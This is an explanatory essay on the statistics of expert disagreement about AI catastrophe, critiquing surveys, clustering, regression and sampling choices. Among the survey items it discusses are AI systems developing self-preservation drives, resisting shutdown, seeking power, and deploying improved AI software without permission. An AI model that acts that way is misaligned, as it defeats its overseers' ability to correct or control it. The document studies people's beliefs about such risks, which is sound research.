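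A reviewer can start from a total that feels right and adjust the steps until they multiply to it, without saying so. The published figures would look the same as if the reviewer had estimated the steps first, so a product that matches the reviewer's overall estimate isn't evidence that the estimate came from the steps.

In the superforecasters' row, the fitted set gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving. But the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave powerful AI by 2100 a median probability of 90%. Their definition was slightly less demanding, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The fitted set therefore reproduces the superforecasters' total but probably misrepresents why they reached it.

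## A survey of 111 AI experts and the search for worldview types

Growiec and Prettner had to guess which beliefs lay behind other people's estimates, but a survey can ask people directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements about AI and concluded that they hold two distinct worldviews, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". If experts fall into types like these, a person's type might explain their estimate of AI catastrophe better than any single belief could. However, Field's analysis grouped statements rather than people, and statements can form two groups even when the people who rated them don't.

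### Nine statements and two views

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers who answered came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was doing the project. Field puts safety researchers at 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of the 111 respondents. But the career percentages fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers, and the averages for safety researchers fit a group of only seven. Some respondents had dropped out before the career question, since only 87 reached the last third of the survey.

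The statements came from 42 interviews about AI risk that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and arguments, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after reading a short text, which changed their answers little. The table gives each group's average rating from before the reading, and its second column shows which of the two views Field assigned each statement to.

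| Statement | View | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
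| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

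To find the views, Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated statements, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The three "tool" statements formed one cluster and the two "agent" statements another. According to Field, people with the tool view tend to want AGI sooner and to know fewer AI safety terms than people with the agent view, who are more likely to work on safety.

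Despite the paper's title, Field reports no numerical estimates of catastrophe from the respondents. The closest substitute is the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, one of three that define the tool view. Someone with a very low estimate would almost automatically agree with it, so the lower worry among people with the tool view follows from how that view is defined. It is also the statement that most divides safety researchers from the other two groups. The three groups differ less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which is supposed to mark the agent view, with averages between 3.35 and 3.71.

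Some experts must also hold parts of both views. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both statements, assuming the same people rated both. By the same calculation, at least 14% expect AIs to be tools without goals and still want researchers to be concerned. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a fear consistent with seeing AI as a tool.

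Field concludes that the disagreement partly reflects different ideas of what AI is. If so, we might expect people who see AI as an agent to think it could have a welfare of its own. But Field found that responses to the statement about AI welfare had little correlation with responses to the others. The clusters may have less to do with what people think AI is than with how dangerous they think it is.

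Field also suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it. Field's table groups the remaining 63% together as people who had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the share who had heard of it is at least 37% and probably higher.

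The link between familiarity and worry is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Field calls it strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so each answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of that may come from safety researchers, who know the term and are also worried.

### Two clusters from a single scale

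Field's way of drawing the network could produce two clusters even if experts differed only in how worried they were. More worried experts might agree more with the two agent statements and less with the three tool statements, with some random variation in every answer. Two statements from the same group might then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different groups a correlation of −0.5. Field's network links only positively correlated statements, so it would show the tool statements in one cluster and the agent statements in another.

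If we reverse the scores for the three tool statements, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2, all ten correlations become 0.5. The five statements then form one cluster, even though the people and their opinions haven't changed.

The choice of statements makes this more likely. Nearly all of them come from arguments over whether to worry about AI, so we would expect worry to be the main thing connecting the answers.

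### How researchers sort people

To find types of people, a researcher has to compare whole sets of answers. K-means clustering treats each person's nine ratings as a point in nine-dimensional space. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and a program places k centres among the points. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

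The program returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. Researchers therefore try several values of k and look for an "elbow", a point after which adding more groups does little to reduce the spread within groups. They may also calculate a silhouette score, which compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. This score requires at least two groups, so it can't show that there is only one. To check for that, researchers can use the gap statistic, which compares the groups with those the same program finds in random data without clusters.

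Suppose that 1,000 people's AI catastrophe estimates form a single bell curve when plotted as log odds, with a quarter of the estimates below 1% and a quarter above 10%. With k set to two, the program splits the curve in the middle, at about 3.2%. The median estimate is 1% in the lower group and 10% in the upper one, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance in the log odds. A researcher might label the groups "skeptics" and "worriers" even though the estimates form a single curve.

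But there is no gap in the estimates between the two groups. About three in ten people gave estimates near the cutoff, between 1.6% and 6.3%. Someone at 3.5% is grouped with people at 60% but not with someone at 3%. Any belief that rises steadily with the estimate will also differ between the groups, so each group will seem to have its own worldview.

Latent class analysis starts from an explicit model. It assumes that each person belongs to one of K hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. Within a class, one answer tells the researcher nothing about another. The probability that someone gives answers y₁ to y_J is then

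P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × ρ₁ₖ × ρ₂ₖ × … × ρ_Jₖ

where πₖ is the share of people in class k and ρⱼₖ is the probability that a member of class k gives answer yⱼ to question j. A program finds the values that make the actual answers most probable, and then calculates each person's probability of belonging to each class.

More classes always fit the data at least as well, so researchers usually choose K with a score that penalises extra ones, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

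BIC = −2 × ln(L) + p × ln(n)

Here L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of values the program estimated, and n is the number of people. A lower BIC is better. Unlike the silhouette score, the BIC can be used to compare models with several classes to a model with only one.

The BIC can still favour too many classes when people differ along a continuous scale. Suppose they differ only in how worried they are. Some people in any class will be more worried than others, so answers within the class will remain correlated, although the model assumes they are independent. Adding a class divides the scale more finely and reduces this correlation, so with enough respondents the BIC will keep favouring more classes.

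Correlations alone can't show whether respondents fall into distinct types. In an invented example, half of the respondents belong to a type with a 75% chance of agreeing with each statement, and the other half to a type with a 25% chance. Every pair of statements then has a correlation of 0.25, exactly Field's threshold. But the correlation would also be 0.25 if there were no types and people's chances of agreeing formed a single hump around 50%, with the right spread.

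The two cases differ only in the full pattern of answers. With eight statements and two types, 9% of people would agree with exactly four statements, 16% with exactly two and 16% with exactly six. On the single scale, four would be the most common number, at 13%. Reversing the tool statements and then counting how many people agreed with each number of statements would help to show which case Field's experts resemble. Field reports only averages, percentages and correlations between pairs of answers.

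In Q methodology, by contrast, each participant ranks a set of statements, often several dozen, on a grid with a fixed number of places from "most disagree" to "most agree". The researcher calculates correlations between people's rankings, then uses factor analysis to find rankings, called factors, that several people broadly share. Researchers commonly keep a factor if it accounts for more variation than one person's ranking would, at least two people match it closely, and they can interpret it.

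The grid has the same number of top places for everyone, so nobody can express alarm by agreeing strongly with everything. Samples are usually small, and researchers choose people for variety, so a Q study can show which viewpoints exist but not how common they are.

### Types in recent surveys

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) studied the general public by applying latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 US adults whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in August 2024. Six of the nine questions they used were about specific concerns, such as job losses, impersonation and the misuse of personal information, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation. They settled on four classes, listed here from least to most concerned.

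| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, with about half "not at all" or "not too" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | At or near the top of the scale |

The answers look much more like four slices of one scale than the four different outlooks that the class names suggest. The BIC also supports this reading. Each additional class added 31 values to estimate and about 266 points to the penalty, yet the score was still falling at seven classes, the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the improvement slowed after that, and because the five-class version included a class with only 1.5% of respondents. These are reasonable grounds for using four classes as a convenient summary, but weak evidence that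 the public divides into four types.

Rafe and colleagues also found that classes with more concern about AI saw local driving hazards, such as speeding, as more serious. They interpret this as a sign of worldviews that shape people's reactions to many risks. It could also be that some people choose strong answers whatever the question. But the classes differed in more than their level of concern, because trust in AI mattered more when respondents compared AI's driving with people's. None of the nine questions was about extinction, so the classes can't show whether worldview types account for people's estimates of AI catastrophe.

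*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of fears about automation in Latin America, has a better design for testing what a type can explain. It sorts people into four classes by their backgrounds, political attitudes, economic outlook and trust in institutions. People in one class, the "optimistic institutionalists", tend to trust their government, parliament and courts. The researchers deliberately left fear of AI out of the classes, then tested whether it differed between them in each survey year from 2017 to 2023. This rules out differences that arise only because the fear is part of a class's definition, as it is in Field's tool view.

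Researchers have also used Q methodology to study opinions about AI. The programme of the Q Conference (2026) includes Dan Layton and Jon Clausen's study of school administrators' views on AI governance, and a separate study of what music fans think of AI-generated songs. To apply the method to catastrophe estimates, a researcher could ask experts to rank statements about technology, evidence and institutions, leaving out any about the size of the risk, and collect their estimates of the risk separately.

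### The two outlooks in the 2023 collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues described a contrast between worldviews without these methods, drawing on the written reasons, video calls and final survey of the 22 forecasters in their adversarial collaboration. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

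The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. They doubted that anyone could predict complicated events by reasoning through many steps. One skeptic, Blake, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group had more confidence in such reasoning and thought base rates were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

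Teshi, a member of the concerned group, called the difference between the two groups "default-success" versus "default-failure". Skeptics multiply the chances of each thing that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned forecasters multiply the chances of each thing that must go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith differed in the same way. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over how many steps extinction would require.

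The concerned group drew on a base rate as well as theory. Its starting point was that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One concerned forecaster lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out this way. The two camps may differ more in which past cases they think resemble AI than in whether they use past cases.

The forecasts offer some support for the part about theory, but they are hard to interpret. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group but wouldn't change the skeptics' minds. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as an example of the concerned group's greater faith in theory. But they acknowledge that a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution counted. Skeptics might ignore the panel's verdict because they distrust either theory or the panel.

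The researchers didn't measure these outlooks separately from the camps, and they knew which camp each person belonged to when they looked for differences. A clustering program would probably find two groups among these 22 people, but only because the recruiters left out people with views in between. Rosenberg and colleagues say a detailed analysis of worldviews was beyond the scope of their study, and they don't know why the camps prefer different kinds of reasoning. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible influences.

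### Many views within each camp

Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that their study measured many sets of views about AI risk, not just two. The skeptics, for example, had several reasons for expecting humanity to survive. Some thought AI would remain a tool, much like the internet, which matches Field's first view. Others expected AI to act as an agent but to share human values, or to remain under the control of people or other AI systems. Still others thought that people and machines would gradually merge, that civilisation would collapse and recover, or that powerful AI would not come into wide use.

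One skeptic, whose alias the researchers withheld, wrote, "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power". But this forecaster expected the outcome to be tolerable, because AI trained on human data would acquire human values. The forecaster thus saw AI as what Field calls an uncontrollable agent, yet gave a low estimate of catastrophe. Gus, another skeptic, gave a 15% chance that AI would seek human extinction and thought some other skeptics would find this too high. But Gus put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 0.5%.

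The concerned group agreed more than the skeptics did on how they would react to news. On seven of the questions, every member who answered would become less worried if the event happened, and on two others every member who answered would become more worried. One of these two was about an AI system that writes better AI software and deploys it without permission. The skeptics gave more mixed answers and more often said that an event would make no difference. But the concerned group disagreed among themselves on the METR question about self-replicating AI and on the question about very fast economic growth.

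The question that would do most to bring a skeptic and a concerned forecaster together varied across the 121 possible pairs. There were 23 such questions, counting the short and long versions of the same question separately. If each camp had a single view, most pairs should have shared the same question. Some of the variety must come from errors in ten-minute guesses.

### When a type explains an estimate

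A type can predict an estimate simply because the estimate is part of its definition. Field's tool view has this problem, and so do some of the beliefs that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the concerned group, such as that the case for extinction is intuitive and that survival requires many specific things to go right. Anyone who firmly holds the second belief and thinks those things unlikely has already given a high estimate in other words. "Default-failure" describes well how such a person thinks, but it doesn't explain why they think that way.

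It would help to remove these beliefs from the definition of the type and then test whether the type predicts the estimate any better than the separate beliefs do. If it doesn't, the type is a convenient name for people who hold those beliefs, and it would be useful to find out which of them matter.

Sometimes a combination of beliefs matters beyond the separate effect of each one. Suppose four equal groups of people differ in whether they think AI will be able to seize control and whether they think it will be inclined to. Those who believe both estimate a 34% chance of catastrophe, and everyone else estimates 2%. A researcher who adds up the average effects of the two beliefs would predict 26% for people who hold both and −6% for people who hold neither. A type defined by holding both beliefs gives the right figure for everyone.

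Some of the skeptics' general beliefs could also be tested on subjects unrelated to catastrophe. Ash argued that a new technology that will be widely available by 2030 should already be reaching consumers, and used virtual reality and household robots as examples. A researcher could ask people how quickly they expect several ordinary technologies to spread, and separately ask for their AI catastrophe estimates. If those who expect slow adoption of virtual reality also give lower estimates, the belief in slow change would predict the estimate without already including a judgment about catastrophe. Another factor, such as age or profession, might still explain both answers.

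## What regression can show with few experts and correlated beliefs

Researchers usually run regressions to rule out explanations such as age or profession. A regression compares people who differ in one belief but are alike in everything else the survey measured. It works best with many respondents whose beliefs vary independently, but surveys of AI catastrophe estimates tend to have few experts, and an expert who holds one alarming belief about AI often holds several.

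### What a coefficient means

A researcher would normally start by converting each estimate, p, into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 10% to 53%. Without the conversion, 0.1% and 1% would count as almost the same answer, and the result would depend mostly on the people with high estimates. The regression equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

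where each x is a belief and each b is a coefficient. A program chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose the result is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4 + 0.5 × power + 0.7 × early

Here "power" is a person's agreement, from 1 to 5, that AI will seek power, and "early" is 1 for someone who expects human-level AI by 2040 and 0 for anyone else. For people with a "power" score of 3, the equation predicts an estimate of 14.2% if they expect human-level AI by 2040 and 7.6% if they expect it later. For people with a score of 1, the figures are 5.7% and 2.9%. Expecting it by 2040 about doubles the odds in both cases, because e^0.7 is about 2, even though the gap in percentage points differs.

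The coefficient of 0.7 compares different people. It doesn't mean that someone like Ines would double the odds she gives catastrophe if a colleague persuaded her that human-level AI was coming sooner. That would follow only if people who expect it early and people who don't were alike in everything else that affects their estimates.

Estimates of exactly 0% have no log odds, so the researcher has to drop them or replace them with a small number, and the choice can matter a lot. Replacing 0% with 0.0001% instead of 0.01% shifts a person's estimate about as far on the log-odds scale as a change from 1% to 50%.

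### How small a correlation a survey can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For n people, the smallest correlation that meets both standards is roughly

r = tanh(2.80/√(n − 3))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, barely changes small numbers and keeps the result below 1.

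This gives 0.57 for the 22 forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. For Field's survey, it gives 0.26 if all 111 respondents answered, and 0.30 for the 87 who reached the last third. The p-values in the appendix imply that the correlations between statements come from about 82 people, which gives 0.31.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, based on 15 correlations between knowledge of three safety concepts and agreement with five statements. Thirteen of the 15 are below 0.25 in absolute value. The median is 0.17, at which each answer accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The strongest is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. A survey of this size would often miss relationships as weak as most of these, so it can't establish whether they exist.

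With 111 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. Only six of the 15 do, but Field marks 11 as significant, including at least three no larger than 0.12. Some of the extra marks would make sense if the analysis counted each person's ratings from before and after the reading as separate answers, which would double the sample size without adding any people.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the true correlation were 0.2, a survey of 82 people would produce a significant result only about 44% of the time. Those significant correlations would average about 0.3, because smaller ones would not have passed the test.

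Adding more beliefs to a regression makes a small sample even less informative. If k beliefs have nothing to do with the estimate, a regression on n people will still appear to explain k/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For ten irrelevant beliefs and 22 people, that is 48%. With 21 beliefs, the regression would fit those 22 people's estimates perfectly, whatever the beliefs were about, and the 2023 collaboration had 37 crux questions.

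### Testing many pairs

Field's nine statements form 36 pairs. If none of them were related, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant correlations on average (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. The survey also covered eight technical concepts and people's preferred timing for AGI. Including these makes 153 pairs, of which seven or eight would be significant by chance on average.

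The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 pairs, a correlation would need a p-value below 0.0014 to count as significant. The paper gives p-values for 15 of the pairs, and none is that low. The smallest, 0.0025, is for the correlation between thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated.

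Nine of the 15 pairs pass the ordinary 5% test, when chance alone would produce about one, so some of the statements are almost certainly related. But the survey is weak evidence that any particular pair is.

In a less prominent result, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a standard machine-learning concept, were more likely to think that AGI was too far away to worry about (r = 0.28, p = 0.011). Knowledge of instrumental convergence was not significantly correlated with that view (r = −0.14). A researcher could use the first correlation to argue that people dismiss AI risk because they know more about machine learning, which is nearly the opposite of Field's suggestion. With so many correlations to choose from, neither explanation should rest on one or two of them.

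### Allowing for a shared cause

A partial correlation measures how far two things still go together after a researcher allows for a third. Suppose that expecting human-level AI soon has a correlation of 0.5 with the AI catastrophe estimate, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with involvement in an AI safety community. Writing B for the belief, E for the estimate and M for involvement, the partial correlation is

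(r_BE − r_BM × r_EM) / √((1 − r_BM²) × (1 − r_EM²)) = (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.02

Among people equally involved, the belief and the estimate have almost no linear relationship. If community life leads people to adopt both, the original 0.5 came entirely from confounding.

But the same three correlations could also arise if people came to expect AI soon, joined the community for that reason, and then raised their estimates after talking to other members. In that case, the belief would affect the estimate by leading people to get involved. The partial correlation would still be 0.02, so a researcher who controlled for involvement would wrongly dismiss the belief as a cause. No calculation with these correlations can distinguish the two histories. A survey that follows the same people over several years could help by recording whether they held the belief before they joined.

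Some controls are clearly consequences of the belief under study. Anyone who comes to think alignment is very hard will probably also stop thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. If a regression includes both beliefs, the second will account for most of what the regression explains, because it is nearly a restatement of the estimate.

Even when the control really is a shared cause, researchers have to measure it well. Suppose they ask a single yes-or-no question about membership, and the answers have a correlation of 0.8 with how involved people really are. If the errors are random, both correlations of 0.7 fall to 0.56, and the partial correlation becomes

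(0.5 − 0.56²)/(1 − 0.56²) = 0.27

This rough control removes slightly less than half of the confounding. The remaining correlation of 0.27 is larger than all but one of Field's 15 correlations between knowledge and belief. A larger sample would only make the researchers more confident of the wrong answer. Career is an even rougher measure of involvement, since it groups academics who have spent years on AI safety forums with those who haven't.

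### What seven safety researchers add

A small group can create a noticeable correlation if its members differ from everyone else on both questions. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave average ratings of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated and 1.29 to the statement that people can always turn AIs off. The averages for all respondents were 3.13 and 2.76. The amount that a group like this adds to a correlation is

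p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

where p is the group's share of the sample, each d is the difference between its average and everyone else's, and each s is the standard deviation of the answers to one statement. With seven safety researchers among 82 people, this comes to

0.085 × 0.915 × 1.71 × 1.61 / (1.19 × 1.32) = 0.14

Even if the two answers were unrelated both among safety researchers and among everyone else, their overall correlation would be 0.14, and about the same with ten safety researchers among 111 people. The other 75 people would need to add only 0.11 to reach the 0.25 that Field required for a link in the network. Recruiting safety researchers differently could therefore have removed links or added new ones.

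Field could check this by recalculating each correlation without the safety researchers. If a correlation stayed about the same, it would hold among ordinary machine-learning researchers too. The paper splits the averages by career, which shows how the groups differ but not whether the beliefs are correlated within each group.

### Beliefs that are hard to separate

When two beliefs almost always occur together, few people hold one without the other, and a regression has to rely on those few to tell the effects apart. Statisticians call this collinearity. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient is larger by a factor of

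1/(1 − r²)

than it would be if they were uncorrelated and the fit were equally good. At a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 5.3. The standard error, which measures a coefficient's uncertainty, is its square root, so it is 2.3 times as large. For separating these two beliefs, 111 people are worth about as much as 21 people whose beliefs are unrelated.

In a hypothetical survey of 87 experts, the belief that AI will seek power and the belief that AI will resist being shut down have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the log odds of catastrophe. A regression on both beliefs, with every variable measured in standard deviations, gives each a coefficient of 0.26 with a standard error of 0.21, so neither is significant. But together the two beliefs account for 26% of the variance in the log odds, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times,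 so it would be a mistake to report that neither belief matters.

Small chance differences in a sample can also make one belief wrongly appear more important than another. If the correlations with the estimate happen to be 0.53 for power-seeking and 0.47 for resisting shutdown, the coefficients become 0.56 and −0.04, and only the first is significant. Another sample of 87 experts might easily reverse that result.

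Regression also tends to give more weight to the belief that a survey measures more accurately. Suppose that only the belief about power-seeking affects the estimate, but the question about it is vague, so the answers correlate at 0.8 with what people really think. The question about shutdown is clear and measures the shutdown belief perfectly. The coefficient for power-seeking then falls to 0.16, while the coefficient for shutdown is 0.34, even though the shutdown belief has no effect on the estimate.

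More respondents would help with the first two problems but not the third. When beliefs are this closely related, researchers can combine them into one score and test whether that shared outlook predicts people's estimates, but they can't then tell which of the beliefs matters. Sorting people into worldview types has the same limitation.

### How recruitment changes a correlation

Leaving out people with middling estimates, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, strengthens correlations by an amount that researchers can calculate. Suppose that in an ordinary population the log odds of catastrophe follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with some belief. If researchers recruit only people with extreme estimates, the correlation in their sample becomes

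r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

where k is the standard deviation of the log odds in the sample divided by that in the population. If the recruits come only from the top and bottom tenths, k is 1.8. A population correlation of 0.3 then appears as 0.49, and one of 0.5 appears as 0.72.

The collaboration found a correlation of 0.72 between expecting very fast economic growth and the AI catastrophe estimate. The correlation might be smaller, perhaps 0.5, among people who weren't selected for their opposing views. That figure is only an illustration, because the two camps weren't precisely the top and bottom tenths of any population, but a correlation of 0.5 would account for 25% of the variance instead of 52%.

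Recruiting by estimate also distorts the regression coefficient, which roughly doubles in the example with a true correlation of 0.5. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people with extreme views about growth, whatever their estimates. The correlation would still be too high, but the coefficient would be right if the relationship is linear.

In such a sample, almost anything that differs between the two opposed camps will predict the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that all the concerned participants were domain experts, while nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Being a superforecaster therefore has a 0.83 correlation with being a skeptic, higher than the correlation for growth. A regression separating camp from profession would depend on the two skeptics who were domain experts.

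Other samples are one-sided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to the different populations, changes in the question and answer format, and two more years of AI progress.

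If the beliefs under study affect who takes part, a one-sided sample can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, half expect human-level AI soon and half have high estimates of catastrophe. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 people. Everyone attends a talk on AI risk except the 25 who hold neither view. In the audience, half of those who expect AI soon have high estimates, compared with all of those who expect it later. A survey of the audience would show a correlation of −0.5, which might suggest that expecting AI soon makes people less worried.

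### Results from larger surveys

The survey behind the 16.2% figure had 2,778 respondents, all published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) uses it to compare the extinction estimates of different groups. One version of the extinction question had 1,321 answers, enough to detect a correlation of 0.08 with 80% power. With that many answers, sample size is not much of a limitation, but confounding is as serious as in a small sample.

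The table converts differences between medians into log odds. For a yes-or-no predictor on its own, the converted difference is the coefficient a median regression would give. The table does not adjust the comparisons for one another.

| Comparison among AI researchers, 2023 | Medians | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought a lot about the subject / had thought little | 9% / 5% | 0.63 |
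| Graduated in Asia / in North America or Europe | 10% / 5% | 0.75 |
| Worked in industry / in academia | 5% / 5% | 0 |

People who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, 9% compared with 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that they may have thought about it because they were already concerned. The paper's results for a related question about extremely bad outcomes are inconsistent. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table lists a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%. The first comparison is therefore safer to use.

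The region where researchers studied predicts their estimates of catastrophe at least as well as how much they have thought about the subject. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia also expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Region could therefore create a correlation between early dates and high estimates even if neither belief affected the other, much as the social circle did among the 100 invented forecasters. A regression of catastrophe estimates on arrival dates should therefore control for region.

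The wording of the question also affected the answers. Respondents were randomly given one of three versions, so confounding can't explain the differences in answers between versions. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" and 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

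Yet the two sets of answers were similar, with 47% of people giving at least 10% on the broader question and 51% on the narrower one. Because many people answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to double the median. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts, which runs the survey, treats the similar results across wordings as evidence that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk. That is reasonable, but if the median is this sensitive, the difference in medians between regions could also reflect a small difference in opinion. A regression that used every answer would be more informative, and anyone can attempt one because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data. However, each respondent received only some of the questions, so a regression on several beliefs would have to leave many people out.

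*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used regression on AI researchers' answers to predict when they expected human-level machine intelligence, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Grace and colleagues report that 524 people took part in that survey, in 2019. The outcome was the logarithm of the date by which a respondent saw a 50% chance of such AI. The coefficient for familiarity with AI safety was 0.140 in the model with career and background predictors, and 0.145 in the model with all the predictors. Researchers more familiar with AI safety expected human-level AI slightly later, but the relationship wasn't significant.

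In the career model, the only significant predictor was whether the answer about familiarity was missing, with a coefficient of −0.532. It's hard to see why skipping a question would make people expect AI sooner, and this may well be a false positive. *Forecasting AI Progress* asks anyone who cites the results to mention that none of the significant ones would survive Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. That method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The paper suggests that the models may have had too many predictors for the sample, or the predictors may not explain people's timelines.

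A newer survey avoids comparing different people by asking each expert about two futures. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a median probability by 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The difference is 1.69 in log odds, more than twice as large as any in the table above. Community membership or a pessimistic temperament can't explain it, because the same people answered both questions. As with any conditional forecasts, though, the experts might not revise their estimates this much if they actually saw slow or rapid progress.

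Researchers could use such answers to check a regression across people. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that two experts both accept the median figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall estimates should be 2.8% and 6.8%. If people with those expectations averaged 2.8% and 20% instead, a regression would give the expected speed of progress a much larger coefficient than the experts' own conditional forecasts justify. The excess would have to come from some other difference between the groups, such as how dangerous they think rapid progress would be.

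## Whether people's own accounts of their reasons hold up

Researchers can use regression to look for the beliefs behind an estimate without relying on people to name them. But people often give their reasons at length, and if those accounts were accurate, they would save researchers a lot of work. Researchers can use them by breaking down opposing arguments to see where they conflict. They can also wait until someone's estimate changes and compare the change with what that person had said would cause one.

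### Arguments on a podcast

Truong, Puranam and Koçak used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI in *Why They Disagree* (2025). Fridman usually interviews guests for two or three hours and raises similar themes with many of them, including LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI. The first version covered 463 episodes up to April 2025, and a revision in September 2026 extended it to episode 493. The guests are influential but unrepresentative. In the first version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men.

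Language models summarised each guest's views on AI, listed the conclusions, and broke down the argument for each conclusion into premises of five types. At each stage, two models (versions of DeepSeek and Claude) worked separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

| Type of premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | Existential risks allow no second chance (Yampolskiy) |
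| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | Making AI systems better also makes them more controllable (LeCun) |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual motion machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) |

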